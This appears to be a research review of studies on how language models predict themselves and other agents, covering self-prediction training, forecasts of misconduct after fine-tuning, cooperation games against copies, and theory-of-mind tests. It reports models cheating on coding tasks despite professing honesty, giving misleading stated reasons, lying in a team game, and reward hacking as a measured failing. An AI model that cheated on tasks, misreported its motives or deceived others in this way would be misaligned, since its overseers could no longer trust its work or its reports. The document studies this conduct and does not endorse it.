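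Before training, neither Qwen model could tell the cases where the opinion had swayed it from the cases where it had not. The smaller model always said that it had been swayed, and the larger one always said that it had not. Nobody has trained agents in ordinary use to predict themselves, so if they predict other models by projection, they may start from a mistaken idea of what they would do themselves.

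After training, the small Qwen model judged claims about itself more accurately than Opus 4.8 did, although Opus is far more capable. This doesn't establish privileged access, because Opus had seen only the conversation and had not been trained on Qwen's habits. For a fair comparison, Karvonen and colleagues repeated Binder and colleagues' test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other, then tested the models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted it as well as the other model predicted itself.

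So training did teach the models about a target, but a model other than the target could learn just as much from the same examples. A possible objection is that training changes a model, so the self-trained model is predicting an earlier version of itself. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by training a version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its forecasts did not improve.

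They also gave Opus three tools that read the target's internal activity, in case it held clues missing from the conversation. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the target was Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without any tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools did not improve the forecasts, either because the internal activity held no additional useful information or because the tools could not extract it.

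### Explanations as evidence of self-knowledge

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by testing whether a model's explanations of its decisions help others predict it. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked each model to make a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two respects, such as age.

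The predictor made one guess without the explanation and one with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. This was between 11% and 36.5% of the possible improvement.

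To test whether an explanation helps just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families they tested. By the formula above, the difference ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

These effects are smaller than they sound. Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation. GPT-5's own explanations gave 35.9% of the possible improvement, which would raise its accuracy to 80.8%. Explanations from models in other families gave 31.7%, which would raise it to 79.5%. Most of an explanation's usefulness therefore does not depend on which model wrote it. In this example, using GPT-5's own explanations instead of those from other families would add about one correct prediction in every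 80.

Mayne and colleagues take this part as evidence of privileged access. They acknowledge that a reasoning model could be using its written reasoning, which the other model never saw. The Gemma models had no written reasoning and still showed an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

### Do the two results conflict?

Karvonen and colleagues trained their outsider on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour, whereas Mayne and colleagues' outsider had no training on the target and had only reached the same answer in one case, perhaps for other reasons. A model's explanation may contain something particular to that model, as Mayne and colleagues found, that an outsider can also learn from enough examples, as Karvonen and colleagues found.

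The objection about similarity also applies to Mayne and colleagues' test. All their substitute explanations came from models in other families, which were probably quite unlike the model being explained. If explanations from a closely related model had helped just as much, the advantage of a model's own explanations would be due to a disposition the two models share. The experiment shows that a model's explanations reflect how it decides, but a comparison with nearly identical models would be needed to show that only that model has this knowledge.

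The studies also disagree directly about whether a target's explanations help predictors. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from targets that had not been trained to explain themselves did not help. Training the targets to do so made their explanations useful to weak predictors but misleading to strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues think the results may differ because the tasks do. A model that judges patients from a short list of features can name the features it relied on, but it is much harder for a model to realise that it misread a function because of the names of two parameters.

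Karvonen and colleagues have more trouble explaining a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which did find privileged access. That study used the same two small models but a narrower task, in which a planted hint may change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Another possibility is that a model has to learn the target's general behavior before it can use any private information, and that this takes longer when the tasks are more varied.

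Who is right may not matter much for predicting other agents. Any advantage a model gets from private knowledge of itself is modest in these experiments, and an outsider that learns from enough of the model's behaviour can sometimes predict it equally well. Even a model that knew itself perfectly might not use that knowledge to predict others.

### Forecasting misconduct

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast misconduct in other models. The forecaster reads a description of a target model, a sample of the planned fine-tuning data, and the definition of a failing such as deception, sycophancy or reward hacking. It then estimates the probability that the fine-tuning will make the failing more common. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 targets on 32 datasets and checked for 16 failings, which gave them more than 5,000 forecasting questions.

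They measured each failing with 200 multiple-choice questions, which each target answered 20 times. In one question about reward hacking, a student says they will judge the model's advice on a paper by the number of relevant references. The bad option recommends adding as many references as possible, relevant or not. They counted a failing as having emerged if the target chose bad options significantly more often after fine-tuning, and by a wider margin than harmless training data would produce.

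The final test had 426 cases, which used the five most capable targets and datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen. The failing occurred in about 22% of the cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.45 |
| 17 leading models, without special training | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four summary measures | 0.79 |
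| A statistical formula using the same four measures | 0.80 |

The leading models did about as well as guessing. On a version of the test in which half the failings emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0%.

Only one of the formula's four measures concerns the particular target, namely how often it already chose the bad option. Used alone, this measure had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. The other three are how often the failing emerged in earlier training runs, how consistently the new data pushes towards it, and how strongly that data encourages misbehaviour in general. The formula relied mostly on the last of these, so the best forecasts came from assessing the training data and required little understanding of the target.

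A model can also rank cases well without giving accurate probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol with the four measures had a Brier score of 0.206 (lower is better), worse than the roughly 0.17 a forecaster would have scored by predicting 22% every time. The formula scored 0.134.

The targets' poor forecasts of themselves are weak evidence against privileged access. As Chen and colleagues note, the targets were less capable than the leading models, so they may just be worse at forecasting. They also had to predict their behavior after new training, and even perfect knowledge of their current inclinations would not show how that training would change them.

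This experiment tests whether models can predict a change in character, as measured by a quiz. The forecaster doesn't learn what task the target will face or what the target will know at the time. None of the experiments above tests whether an agent can predict that another agent will cheat on a particular task, given what that agent knows.

### From harmless behaviour to cheating

Models may predict their own cheating less accurately than their harmless behaviour. Developers have no reason to train a model to misreport the second character of its answers. They do train models to speak and act honestly, and this training may improve what models say more than what they do. We saw that GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 workplace dilemmas but cheated on most of its coding tasks. Ozer and Nti found the same gap in two other models. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the shortcut in 2 of 200 dilemmas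 but cheated in all 120 coding runs. Kimi K3 never chose it but cheated in 83 runs. However, these models were choosing what to do in a story, and might have predicted their behaviour on the coding tasks more accurately if asked directly.

The models' stated reasons were also misleading. When Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine having human impulses, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals to take shortcuts and cited the risk of getting caught for none of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus often mentioned that risk. A forecaster that relied on these reasons would have done worse here than one that attributed no motives, because it would have expected an audit to deter DeepSeek and Qwen but not GPT-5.6. In the coding tasks, the prospect of an audit cut GPT-5.6's cheating rate from 97% to 75% and had no clear effect on the other two.

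What a model says about itself can also depend on how it is asked, which may affect forecasts that a model makes by asking itself what it would do. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between money now and more money later, and used the answers to estimate how steeply they discounted the future. Telling a model that it was under pressure raised this discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation. The same sentence raised it 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers, probably because the model took the repeated question as a request to answer differently.

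Moral questions were also difficult in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. Explanations gave 42.8% of the possible improvement in predictions on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. Anyone who believed this would have expected it to let the car continue again when the experimenters swapped the men and the women, but it swerved into the men.

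Task length is another problem. A model may be able to simulate a one-word answer internally before it replies, but cheating often comes after hundreds of actions, when an agent has tried the permitted route and failed. A model cannot simulate that whole sequence internally before it gives a forecast.

The finding that outsiders can learn a target's habits from examples seems more likely to carry over. It doesn't depend on the behaviour being harmless, and a record of actions is especially useful when a model's account of itself is unreliable. But the outsiders in Karvonen and colleagues' study had almost 24,000 examples. An agent that meets another on a message board may have only a few messages to learn from, so it would have to rely much more on base rates, what it can infer about the other agent's situation, or its own inclinations.

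## Games in which models must anticipate an opponent or a copy

In a game, a player's payoff depends partly on what the other player does, so predicting the other player's move can help it score higher. A model that is simply asked for a forecast has no such incentive. Researchers can try to infer a model's prediction from its choice in the game. They can also change one thing at a time, such as who the other player is or what the model is told about that player.

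### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models a version with these payoffs (yours comes first):

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

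Defecting earns you one more point whatever the other player does. But two players who both defect get one point each, when they could have had two each by both cooperating.

Now suppose that the other player is your copy and will probably choose as you do. Let p be the probability that its choice matches yours. If you cooperate, you can expect 2p points. If you defect, you can expect p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p points. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 2p > 3 − 2p, which means p must be above 75%.

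Kundu and colleagues get a threshold of 50% from the same table because they interpret similarity differently. In their version, the other player copies your choice with probability s and otherwise decides independently. Cooperating gains you a point if it copies you (2 instead of 1) and loses you a point if it doesn't, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Under both interpretations, cooperating is better when the other player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if you do. You would break even if that player's chance of cooperating were 75% when you cooperate and 25% when you defect. A model told that it is "70% similar" to its partner should defect if 70% is the chance that their choices match, but cooperate if 70% is the chance that the partner copies it.

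Causal decision theorists reject both calculations. They argue that your choice has no effect on the other player's, so you should treat theirs as fixed, and then defecting always earns the extra point. Evidential decision theorists accept the calculations because your choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. Dawes defended projection in much the same way by treating a person's own choice as a sample of one, except that in these games the player hasn't chosen yet.

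The prisoner's dilemma is therefore an awkward test of prediction. When Kundu and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that the other player was 100% similar, it sometimes reasoned that both players would defect because both would see the advantage. It was projecting its own reasoning onto the other player, and its prediction would be correct if that player were a real copy. A model that cooperates because it expects its copy to cooperate is also projecting, and would also be correct. The two models choose differently because they disagree about decision theory, even though both may predict their copies perfectly.

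A base rate would also predict nearly all the choices here, because recent models almost always defect in one-off games. The eight recent models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected essentially every time when they had no information about the other player. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports much the same for six models across several games of this type. They averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), and only GPT-4o, an old model, ever cooperated.

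### A stranger that decides as you do

A model that cooperates more with its copy than with a stranger might do so because it favours copies as such, as people favour relatives, or because it expects the copy to choose as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. The key manipulation was telling a model whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as it did. Models cooperated as much with a stranger that would reach the same conclusion as with a copy that would.

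The models seemed to recognise themselves, but their choices depended on how closely they inferred the other player's policy was correlated with their own. This counts against the idea that they are loyal to their copies. Of the four explanations of a correct forecast, projection fits best, as long as the model projects only onto partners it has reason to think are similar. A base rate fits less well because it would be the same for every stranger. Mental-state attribution could also produce the result, but it isn't necessary, because the model can use the information without representing what the other player believes.

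However, the experimenters supplied the correlation, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board had to judge for themselves how alike they were. A statement about similarity may also encourage a model to cooperate whether or not it changes the model's expectations. The experiments by Kundu and colleagues help with both points.

In one experiment, nine models were told how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and each made ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as similarity approached 100%.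 GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

Some of the models seem to have calculated whether to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5 and then to 10, and raised the payoff for exploiting a cooperator by the same amounts. This lowers the similarity threshold for cooperating from 50% to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then began to cooperate almost always at similarities of 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior. But the models didn't always follow the calculation. In a three-player game the threshold is still 50%, yet DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

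The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was informative. In some trials, they were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to the players. Such a score doesn't help predict how the other player will choose, but Gemini and Claude cooperated more when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, though at a score of 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was currently unavailable. People can be swayed similarly. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

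So a model that cooperates with a "similar" player may not be predicting that player any better. The same doubt applies to Za and colleagues' correlated stranger, although their statement was about the other player's conclusion, which is far more relevant than a coin toss.

Models also overestimated their similarity when they had to judge it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers agreed so rarely that models that saw the true rate of agreement nearly always defected, earning 1.02 points on average. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. The inflated ratings were partly self-fulfilling, because high ratings on both sides often led both models to cooperate. High scores don't lead to mutual cooperation with a partner like GPT-5.4 mini, which defected whatever the score, even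 though its answers on tests of personality and moral judgment agreed closely with those of other models. A Gemini agent that cooperated with it because of such a score would get nothing.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, studied agents that had to infer similarity from experience, such as the record of their earlier games together. The agents planned ahead and consistently settled into stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a theoretical agent that is uncertain about its own decision procedure. As it deliberates, it learns what it is inclined to do and treats this as evidence about a partner that has behaved similarly so far. The agents on the message board were in a comparable position, since they could read one another's messages but had no similarity score. However, an agent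 with a record of past games can also predict its partner by extrapolating from that record, without reasoning about itself.

Other studies of cooperation pair each model only with itself. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), for example, covers 10,000 such pairs drawn from five models. The identification problem is clearest in these pairs, because two copies with a habit of cooperating will cooperate whether or not either expects the other to.

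Projection between different models should work better in some games than in others. Across 38 games, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different companies and generations have grown alike in how they compete but not in how much they cooperate. Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions. A forecaster that projected its own response to that instruction onto a model from another family could therefore predict a change in the wrong direction.

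A short record of behaviour may be a better guide. Za and colleagues could predict a model's choices in new scenarios from its choices in 5 to 10 others, with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean doing no better than always guessing the average. Karvonen and colleagues' outsiders had far more to learn from, so an agent that has seen little of another agent's behaviour may still be able to predict it. But Za and colleagues chose their scenarios for this purpose, while an agent usually has only the behaviour it happens to have seen.

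### Changing only the opponent's label

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that accepts the causal argument can ignore what it expects the other player to do, but in the game "guess two-thirds of the average", the best choice depends on those expectations. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to guess at random, the average will be about 50, so your best guess is 33. If you expect them to have worked that out, your best guess is 22, and if you expect them to have gone one step further, it is 15. The sequence ends at 0, which perfectly rational players would all choose if each knew that the others were rational too. A guess therefore shows roughly how much reasoning a player expects from the others. People usually guess between 22 and 33.

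Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and each model played 50 times under each description. For 21 of the models, the description clearly mattered:

| Opponents | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
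| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models like you | 0 | 3.7 |

Kim calls this self-awareness and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than people. Nearly all of the effect came from changing the opponents from humans to AIs. Adding "like you" made little difference, partly because 12 of the 21 models already had a median guess of 0 against other AIs and could go no lower. It lowered the median of the other nine by 0.25 to 5 points. Kim also reports that all 21 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but the group included only models that did so.

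Kim distinguishes the general stereotype that AIs are more rational than people from self-modelling, in which a model reasons about how it makes its own decisions. He takes the extra drop for "like you" as evidence of self-modelling. A stereotype could also produce this drop if "models like you" sound cleverer than "other models". The paper gives two descriptions of the prompt's wording, one of which calls the AI opponents "advanced". If the models saw that word, the prompt supplied the stereotype.

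When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a model that only assumes its copies will choose the same number it does has no reason to guess 0. Whatever the number, all the players are equally far from the target, so they tie. To prefer 0, the model has to expect its copies to reason that each guess should be two-thirds of the expected average, and to repeat that step all the way to 0. It could have learned to expect this from any textbook that presents 0 as the rational answer.

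Kim's figures also suggest that the stereotype was inaccurate, since the models that guessed 0 overestimated the other AIs. Across all 28 models, the average guess against other AIs was about 8.6. In a contest with one player from each model, the target would have been a little under 6, so a guess of 6 would usually have beaten a guess of 0. The models could not know which AIs they would face, and a few old models with very high guesses raised the average. Still, a player that was good at predicting a mixed group of AIs would have allowed for some weak ones.

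*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested labels in a multi-round game in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. The prompt described a model's opponents either as "another AI agent" or as the model itself, by name. The label changed how much the models contributed. In one of the experiments, each model played against three other instances of itself under both labels, so the difference can't have come from the opponents' dispositions. Za and colleagues' result suggests that the label matters because a model that sees its own name expects matching choices. But a model may also have absorbed opinions about that name from its training text, such as that Claude is cooperative, and these would change its contributions without any thought about itself.

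A label effect therefore shows that a model has some expectation about a kind of player, but not that it has worked out anything about the particular player it faces. The model needs a chance to watch the other player and respond in order to do that.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play the same game many times against each other, simple strategies and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but had more trouble coordinating. In one coordination game, both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, and people often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 adapted to a partner that took turns, but only when prompted to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own.

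This suggests that a model can have a good prediction available and not use it. *Position*, a paper by Matthew Riemer and others, calls the ability to predict what another agent will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to that agent "functional theory of mind". It measures functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points a player loses compared with the best possible response.

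The paper's main example is rock-paper-scissors against a partner that plays the same move, say Rock, 100 times in a row. After a few rounds, a sensible player should answer with Paper every time. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player that picks at random averages 0 and has a regret of 1 point per round compared with always playing Paper.

| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round |
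|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly, yet played hardly better than at random. Game theory recommends mixing the three moves evenly against an opponent that might exploit any pattern, but this wastes easy wins against one that only plays Rock. Poor prediction was not the only obstacle, since Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round when its prompt included the partner's actual next move. The program lost less, even though it had to learn the partner's habit from scratch.

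The DeepSeek model, trained in step-by-step reasoning, showed the opposite pattern, playing very well but predicting badly. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have lost 0.54 points per round. It also did poorly at rock-paper-scissors when the partner responded to its moves, with a regret of 0.91. All these models are old, but their results show that a model can be good at playing or at predicting without being good at both.

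Even "literal theory of mind" is a generous name by the standard used here, because the learning program scored highest on it by counting past moves. That is extrapolation from behaviour, and a partner that always plays Rock gives a player no beliefs to track. *Position* deliberately sets aside how a prediction comes about. Its results are more relevant to the idea that a choice reveals an expectation, since Llama 2's moves revealed almost nothing about what it expected. Similarly, an agent that keeps working honestly while its rivals cheat may have predicted their cheating correctly without changing its plans, and an agent that guards against cheating may have learned the precaution in training without expecting anyone in particular to cheat.

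### Opponents that form beliefs

Testing whether a model tracks beliefs during play requires an opponent whose beliefs are known. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses such opponents in a version of hide-and-seek where each player picks one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some of the opponents are programs that estimate what the model will do next and update the estimate after every round. The more sophisticated programs also assume that the model is learning about them. The researchers can read off a program's exact beliefs and action probabilities at any moment.

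Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. Against the most sophisticated program in its training, its average score as seeker over a 50-round match rose from −13.5 to +2.3. As hider it still lost on average, but by 1.2 points instead of 14.4. A second version, which learned to write out a strategy and a prediction before moving, also improved in both roles. But when asked for the probability the opponent assigned to its next action, this version was less accurate than always answering 50%. A player can choose correctly in this game with a very rough idea of its opponent, because there are only two actions and any forecast above 50% for one of them leads to the same move.

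Knowing what kind of opponent it faced helped Qwen a great deal. Xie and colleagues trained another version of Qwen to forecast the opponent's actions, and gave it a description of the program it faced and that program's settings. Its forecasts were accurate with the description, but the error more than quadrupled when it had only the record of play. More varied training recovered part of the lost accuracy.

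GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, also did worse than a constant answer when it read records of play and reported what the opponent believed. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true belief at each decision, the number of best choices it made rose from 36 of 54 to 52 of 54. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the decisions, GPT-5.4 chose worse than it had with its own reports, so the content of the belief mattered. GPT-5.4 was evidently much better at using a belief it was given than at inferring one. Xie and colleagues point out that even this use may be simple, because a rule as short as "if it expects 1, it will do this" would turn the belief into a move.

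The agents at OpenAI mostly had the easier task of being told what other agents had seen, as when one told the others that it hadn't seen its flag. When the agent that founded the message board had to infer what the others had seen, it got this wrong.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in two games. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer and adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. In some runs, the prompt asked the model to predict the employer's choice before each move.

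| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

All three models earned much more when prompted to predict the opponent's choice first, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were more accurate than a coin toss. Gemini's were less accurate than a coin toss, yet it gained 8.2 points per round. Success in this game, too, did not require an accurate forecast of the opponent. The prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable. Across the eight groups of players, those that changed their choice more often tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.74). Frequent switching should make a player harder to exploit for a program that learns from past choices. Without the prompt, GPT-5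 earned 26.6 points, about the same as the human players.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned to different depths. The simplest program didn't consider how its opponent reasoned, while the deeper ones tried to anticipate an opponent that was anticipating them. A strategy that beat one program could lose to another, so doing well against all three required tracking the opponent in some way. GPT-5 did this better than the human participants.

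Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to GPT-5's choices to find out how it made them. In some, the player reasons about the opponent's reasoning, and in others it only learns which moves have worked. They conclude that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to match the opponent. This is the best evidence from these games that a language model can track another player. Xie and colleagues caution that such a fit compares descriptions of behaviour and need not identify the computation that produced it. A description based on beliefs can fit best even if GPT-5 used a rule that was left out of the comparison.

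## Tests of whether models track another's beliefs

Mental-state attribution can explain a correct forecast only if the forecaster can distinguish another agent's beliefs from its own knowledge. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models can do this. Michal Kosinski tested models on false-belief stories like the one about Sally and her marble, and found that larger models did better. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman replied that the models' performance collapsed after trivial changes to the stories that would not confuse anyone following the characters' beliefs.

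Both results make sense if the models had learned the familiar story better than the reasoning behind it. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly when a story copied the Sally-Anne plot. On randomly generated stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two criteria for a valid test, which Quesque and Rossetti formalised in 2020. The test must require the subject to separate another's mental state from its own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler processes such as matching keywords. The Sally-Anne test no longer meets the second criterion, though it still meets the first, because a model may answer correctly by recognising the plot.

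### Tell, ask or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game in which a model has to act on what others know. The game's wording is unfamiliar, since twelve distinctive phrases from it were rare or absent in four public collections of training text totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens.

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. All four start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. They move objects between the containers, and they come and go. A player outside the room doesn't see what happens inside. At the end, the prompt names a player who will have to say what one of the containers holds. Before that player answers, the model can tell a player what is in a container, ask a player, or pass. A correct answer earns the named player's team a point, and telling or asking deducts half a point.

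In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. If the model says nothing, B will answer "apple" and score nothing. If the model tells B about the ball, the team loses half a point for the message but gains one for B's correct answer. But if B had stayed and watched, B would have answered correctly anyway, and the message would have wasted half a point.

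Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios of this kind and ran each one ten times on each of 28 models, changing the objects and containers. Ten people from Slack channels on AI alignment also played each scenario once. They were not a typical sample, but they did well on every task, which shows that the rules are clear enough. The scenarios test whether a player can recognise four things: whether it knows the answer itself, whether its teammate knows it, whether an absent teammate's belief is true or false, and whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent. A player that always gives the same response scores 50% on each.

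Ackerman reports that among models that had to reply with only an action, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. More recent ones reached human level on the tasks about other players, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. Letting models reason in writing first largely closed this gap. The best of them were nearly perfect at all four tasks, and several matched people on self-knowledge.

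The line at GPT-5 is less sharp than this suggests. Ackerman ran two follow-up tests on models that had shown at least partial success without written reasoning, and these included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which both came out before GPT-5. One follow-up replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but asked about the players' knowledge in words. The table gives average scores:

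| What the model had to recognise | Ordinary game | States listed | Question in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Whether an absent teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% | not tested |

The fall from 89% to 64% in the first column suggests the shortcut of telling B whenever B has left. This always works when the task is to recognise whether B knows, because B is in the room if B knows and outside if B doesn't. In the next task B is outside in every scenario, so the shortcut is right only half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made this mistake when it had to answer without reasoning. After B saw an orange go into the bag and left, nobody touched the bag, but the model still paid to tell B about the orange. Researchers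 suspected that children who fail true-belief tasks use a similar shortcut.

The 99.7% in the last column doesn't prove otherwise, because Ackerman asked that question only in scenarios where B's belief was false, and in those scenarios telling B is always correct. The models' usual mistake was to tell B something B already believed, and Ackerman didn't ask them to state what B believed in those cases.

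A further experiment by Ackerman gives better evidence that models track beliefs. The experiment lengthened some stories with irrelevant events and made others harder by adding changes in what players knew or believed. In one of the harder stories, moves made while B was away first made B's belief false and then true again. Among models that had succeeded at these tasks without written reasoning, the irrelevant events made no consistent difference to accuracy, but the extra changes of belief lowered it. This rules out the crudest shortcut, checking only whether B had left, because the extra changes would not have affected a model that used it. It does not rule out slightly better shortcuts, such as checking whether anyone had touched the container since B left. A model using that shortcut would also have lost accuracy, because it would tell B about a change that a later move had undone.

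By contrast, GPT-4o mini was right only 16% of the time when asked what B falsely believed. Whenever it was wrong, it named what the container really held, as a model would if it projected its own knowledge onto B.

The game also gave models a reason to deceive. If an opponent correctly believes that the apple is in the bag, lying loses half a point but may stop the other team from gaining a whole one. Models that could reason first lied more often and chose better when to lie. But the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the study lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may be due to training in good character. A model may therefore be able to represent a false belief even if it never exploits one.

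### What failure at self-knowledge rules out

In one seemingly easy scenario from the self-knowledge task, C puts an apple in the box, then the model's own character leaves while the others stay. The model will have to say what is in the box. GPT-5 passed without reasoning, but with reasoning it noticed that the others could have moved the apple, and asked B.

The scoring makes passing somewhat reasonable, but it can't be the main reason the models failed. A player that passes can expect q points, where q is the probability that the apple is still there, while one that asks its teammate gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Asking is better only if q is below one half, and the story gives no indication that players usually move things. But with the same payoffs, the models chose correctly 92% of the time when the list included a reminder that things can happen while they are out of the room. And when Ackerman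 asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake, they were right only 62% of the time.

Some models could tell what a teammate knew but not what they knew themselves. This suggests that they did not use a model of themselves to work out what others knew. If they had, they should have done at least as well on the self-knowledge task, where they could use that model directly.

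The inference rules out one form of projection, Goldman's version of simulation, which starts from recognising a state in oneself. A model that doesn't recognise its own ignorance can't use this method to work out that B is ignorant.

This argument does not work against a model that runs its own policy on B's information. Such a model takes what B saw (an apple went into the bag) and produces the answer it would give itself, "apple". It then compares that answer with the ball that is really there and tells B. It never needs to represent itself as knowing or not knowing anything. Even a model that is overconfident about stale information will simulate B well here, because B will also answer from stale information. This is closer to Gordon's version, which needs no introspection, and is the kind of projection that would be easiest for copies of a model.

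The inference also calls for caution because the stories give the model different information in the two cases. When B misses a move, the story describes it, but when the model's own character misses one, the story leaves it out, since the player could not have seen it. The model then has to realise that something might have happened that it has not read about. The difficulty may therefore lie in imagining unmentioned events, whoever missed them. Separating these explanations would require scenarios in which both the model and B have left the room, and the model has to judge whether B's information could be out of date.

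The gap also mostly disappeared when models reasoned in writing. The agents on OpenAI's message board reasoned at length before they acted, so we can infer little from Ackerman's result about whether they relied on a model of themselves.

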